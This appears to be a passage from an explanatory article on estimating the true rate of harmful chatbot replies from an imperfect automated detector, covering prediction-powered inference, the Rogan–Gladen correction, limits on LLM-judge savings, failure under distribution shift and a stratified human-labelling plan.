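Prediction-powered inference is a way to correct the count without estimating recall or specificity. It starts with the machine's rate for all the replies and adds the average difference between the human and machine labels in a random sample:

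estimate = machine's overall rate + (human rate in sample − machine's rate in sample)

Suppose people label 2,000 random replies and find 22 harmful ones, or 1.1%. The detector flagged 125 of the same replies, or 6.25%, and 5.85% of all replies. The estimated rate of harmful replies is then 5.85% + (1.1% − 6.25%) = 0.7%. Any one estimate can be too high or too low, but the estimates are correct on average, however bad the detector is.

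Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this method is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples. In this example, though, it is less precise than the human labels alone, because the detector's many false alarms add noise. The remedy is to give the machine less weight:

estimate = human rate in sample + weight × (machine's overall rate − machine's rate in sample)

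A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine's flags. The best weight here is about 0.15, which gives 1.1% + 0.15 × (5.85% − 6.25%) = 1.04%. The sample happened to contain slightly too many flagged replies, so the formula lowers the human figure a little.

The table shows each method's 95% margin of error with 2,000 random human labels and a true rate of 1%, calculated using the formulas that Chen and colleagues give.

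| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±1.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±1.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±0.41 points |

The detector labelled all 100,000 replies, but the best use of its labels reduces the margin only from 0.44 to 0.41 points.

### How many human labels a judge can save

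Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, explain why the gain is so small. If *r* is the correlation between the human and machine labels, the best possible correction makes each human label worth at most this many labels:

1 / (1 − r²)

For the retailer's detector, r² is about 0.13, so 2,000 human labels do the work of about 2,300.

The paper's main result is that r² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model gives a correct or acceptable answer. The judge can then at best halve the number of human labels needed, no matter how many replies it grades. If a chatbot gives acceptable replies 99% of the time, this limit applies unless the judge agrees with people on more than 99% of the chatbot's replies. The limit therefore applies to many checks of fairly safe chatbots.

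The proof assumes yes-or-no labels, a random sample of cases for people to label, and a correction that is right on average. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a score between 0 and 1. In their experiments with yes-or-no labels, using a judge cut the number of human labels needed by less than half, except when strong models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker one. High agreement between the judge and human labels doesn't guarantee any savings. The researchers point out that the limit also applies to human judges, so a company can't avoid it by replacing an LLM judge with crowd workers to save on experts.

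An automated judge can save more human labels if judging replies is easier than writing acceptable ones. If 30% of the chatbot's replies were harmful, the detector would be right 93.5% of the time, while the chatbot would give acceptable replies only 70% of the time. Each human label would then be worth about 3.5 labels used without the detector. Automated judges are therefore less useful for measuring better chatbots.

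Another option is to accept an estimate that may be slightly wrong on average in exchange for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses the human labels to estimate a plausible range for the judge's error rates, then rules out any answer that would need rates outside it. A version that also groups cases by the judge's confidence had up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative tested. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. The estimate can be biased if the true error rates lie outside the range.

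### When the correction fails

A detector's error rates on one set of replies may not apply to another. Suppose the retailer updates its chatbot, and the new writing style lowers the detector's specificity from 95% to 94%. The share of harmful replies stays at 1%, but the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old specificity gives 2.2%. The retailer would think the update had more than doubled the share of harmful replies.

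The same mistake can hide harm to a small group. Suppose 3% of the chatbot's Spanish replies are harmful, and the detector's recall is only 40% in Spanish. It would flag 6.05% of the Spanish replies, barely more than the 5.85% it flags in English. The formula would estimate that 1.2% of the Spanish replies are harmful if it used the English error rates.

Comparisons between systems are especially risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the use of one calibration sample to correct the scores of two models. On biology questions, one judge's recall + specificity − 1 was 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by this value, and dividing by 0.09 magnifies an error more than tenfold. In one comparison, the corrected scores ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler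 recommends reporting the value and its uncertainty for each model, and distrusting the comparison if the two values differ or either is low.

Companies often ask staff to read only the flagged replies, since most of the known problems are there. As with Petri's flagged conversations, this leaves the detector's recall unknown. It also makes the correction impossible, because within the flagged replies recall is always 100% and specificity always 0%, so the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by zero. Chen and colleagues assume instead that people label a random sample of cases.

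The formula also divides by zero if the detector flags nothing, and the gate at the Singapore ordering service flagged none of the conversations in a batch of 100. Prediction-powered inference still works in this case, but its estimate is just the rate that human labelers found in the sample.

Even a perfect correction only makes the machine's count match the raters' labels. If the raters mistake harmless African American English for abuse, the corrected count will include it too.

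### A sampling plan

Suppose the retailer can pay for 3,000 human labels a month. It should divide the month's 100,000 replies into flagged and unflagged ones and draw a random sample from each. With the detector from the earlier examples, it could expect roughly these results:

| | All replies | Replies people label | Harmful replies found | Estimated harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,850 | 1,000 | 154 | 901 |
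| Unflagged | 94,150 | 2,000 | 2 | 94 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,000 | 156 | 995 |

To get the last column, the retailer multiplies the harmful share in each sample by the number of replies that the sample represents. These estimates add up to 1.0% of all replies. Without this step, the retailer would divide 156 by 3,000 and get 5.2%, which is too high because flagged replies are heavily overrepresented in the samples.

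The margin of error is about ±0.19 points, compared with ±0.36 if the retailer drew all 3,000 replies at random. With random sampling, the retailer would need more than three times as many labels to reach the smaller margin. This gain doesn't contradict the result from Dorner and colleagues, which applies only when every reply is equally likely to be in the sample.

The estimate of missed harm is much rougher because it depends on only two harmful replies, found in a sample of 2,000 unflagged ones. That result is compatible with about 11 to 340 missed replies in the whole month, which would put the detector's recall between about 73% and 99%. Combining several months narrows the range if neither the chatbot nor the detector has changed. If the detector gives scores, the retailer can also sample more heavily from unflagged replies just below the threshold, where missed harm is more likely.

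Small groups need their own samples. If 2% of the replies are in Spanish, a random sample of 3,000 contains only about 60 of them. Even if all 60 are acceptable, up to 5% of the Spanish replies could be harmful. If the retailer samples 600 Spanish replies instead and all are acceptable, the upper limit falls to 0.5%. It must still weight Spanish replies at 2% when it calculates the overall rate.

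Real conversations are unlikely to supply enough harmful examples to measure the detector's recall in Spanish. Sabadin and colleagues suggest about 200 per language, and if 1% of the Spanish replies are harmful, the retailer would have to read ten months of replies to find that many. Spanish speakers can write harmful examples instead, but these only show how well the detector recognises such text, not how often the chatbot produces it.

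At least three people should label the same 100 or more replies, so that the retailer can measure their agreement and test whether a model could replace one of them. For insults, the raters should include members of the targeted groups. Raters should not see the detector's result, which might influence them. The retailer should keep each person's label as well as the majority's, and draw a new sample after any change to the chatbot, the detector or the policy.

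Reading the 2,000 unflagged replies takes about 33 hours and turns up only two harmful ones, so a manager might stop the reading to save money. If the detector's recall then fell from 90% to 50%, perhaps because customers had started using new slang, the flagged rate would fall from 5.85% to 5.45%, and the retailer would probably conclude that its chatbot had become safer.
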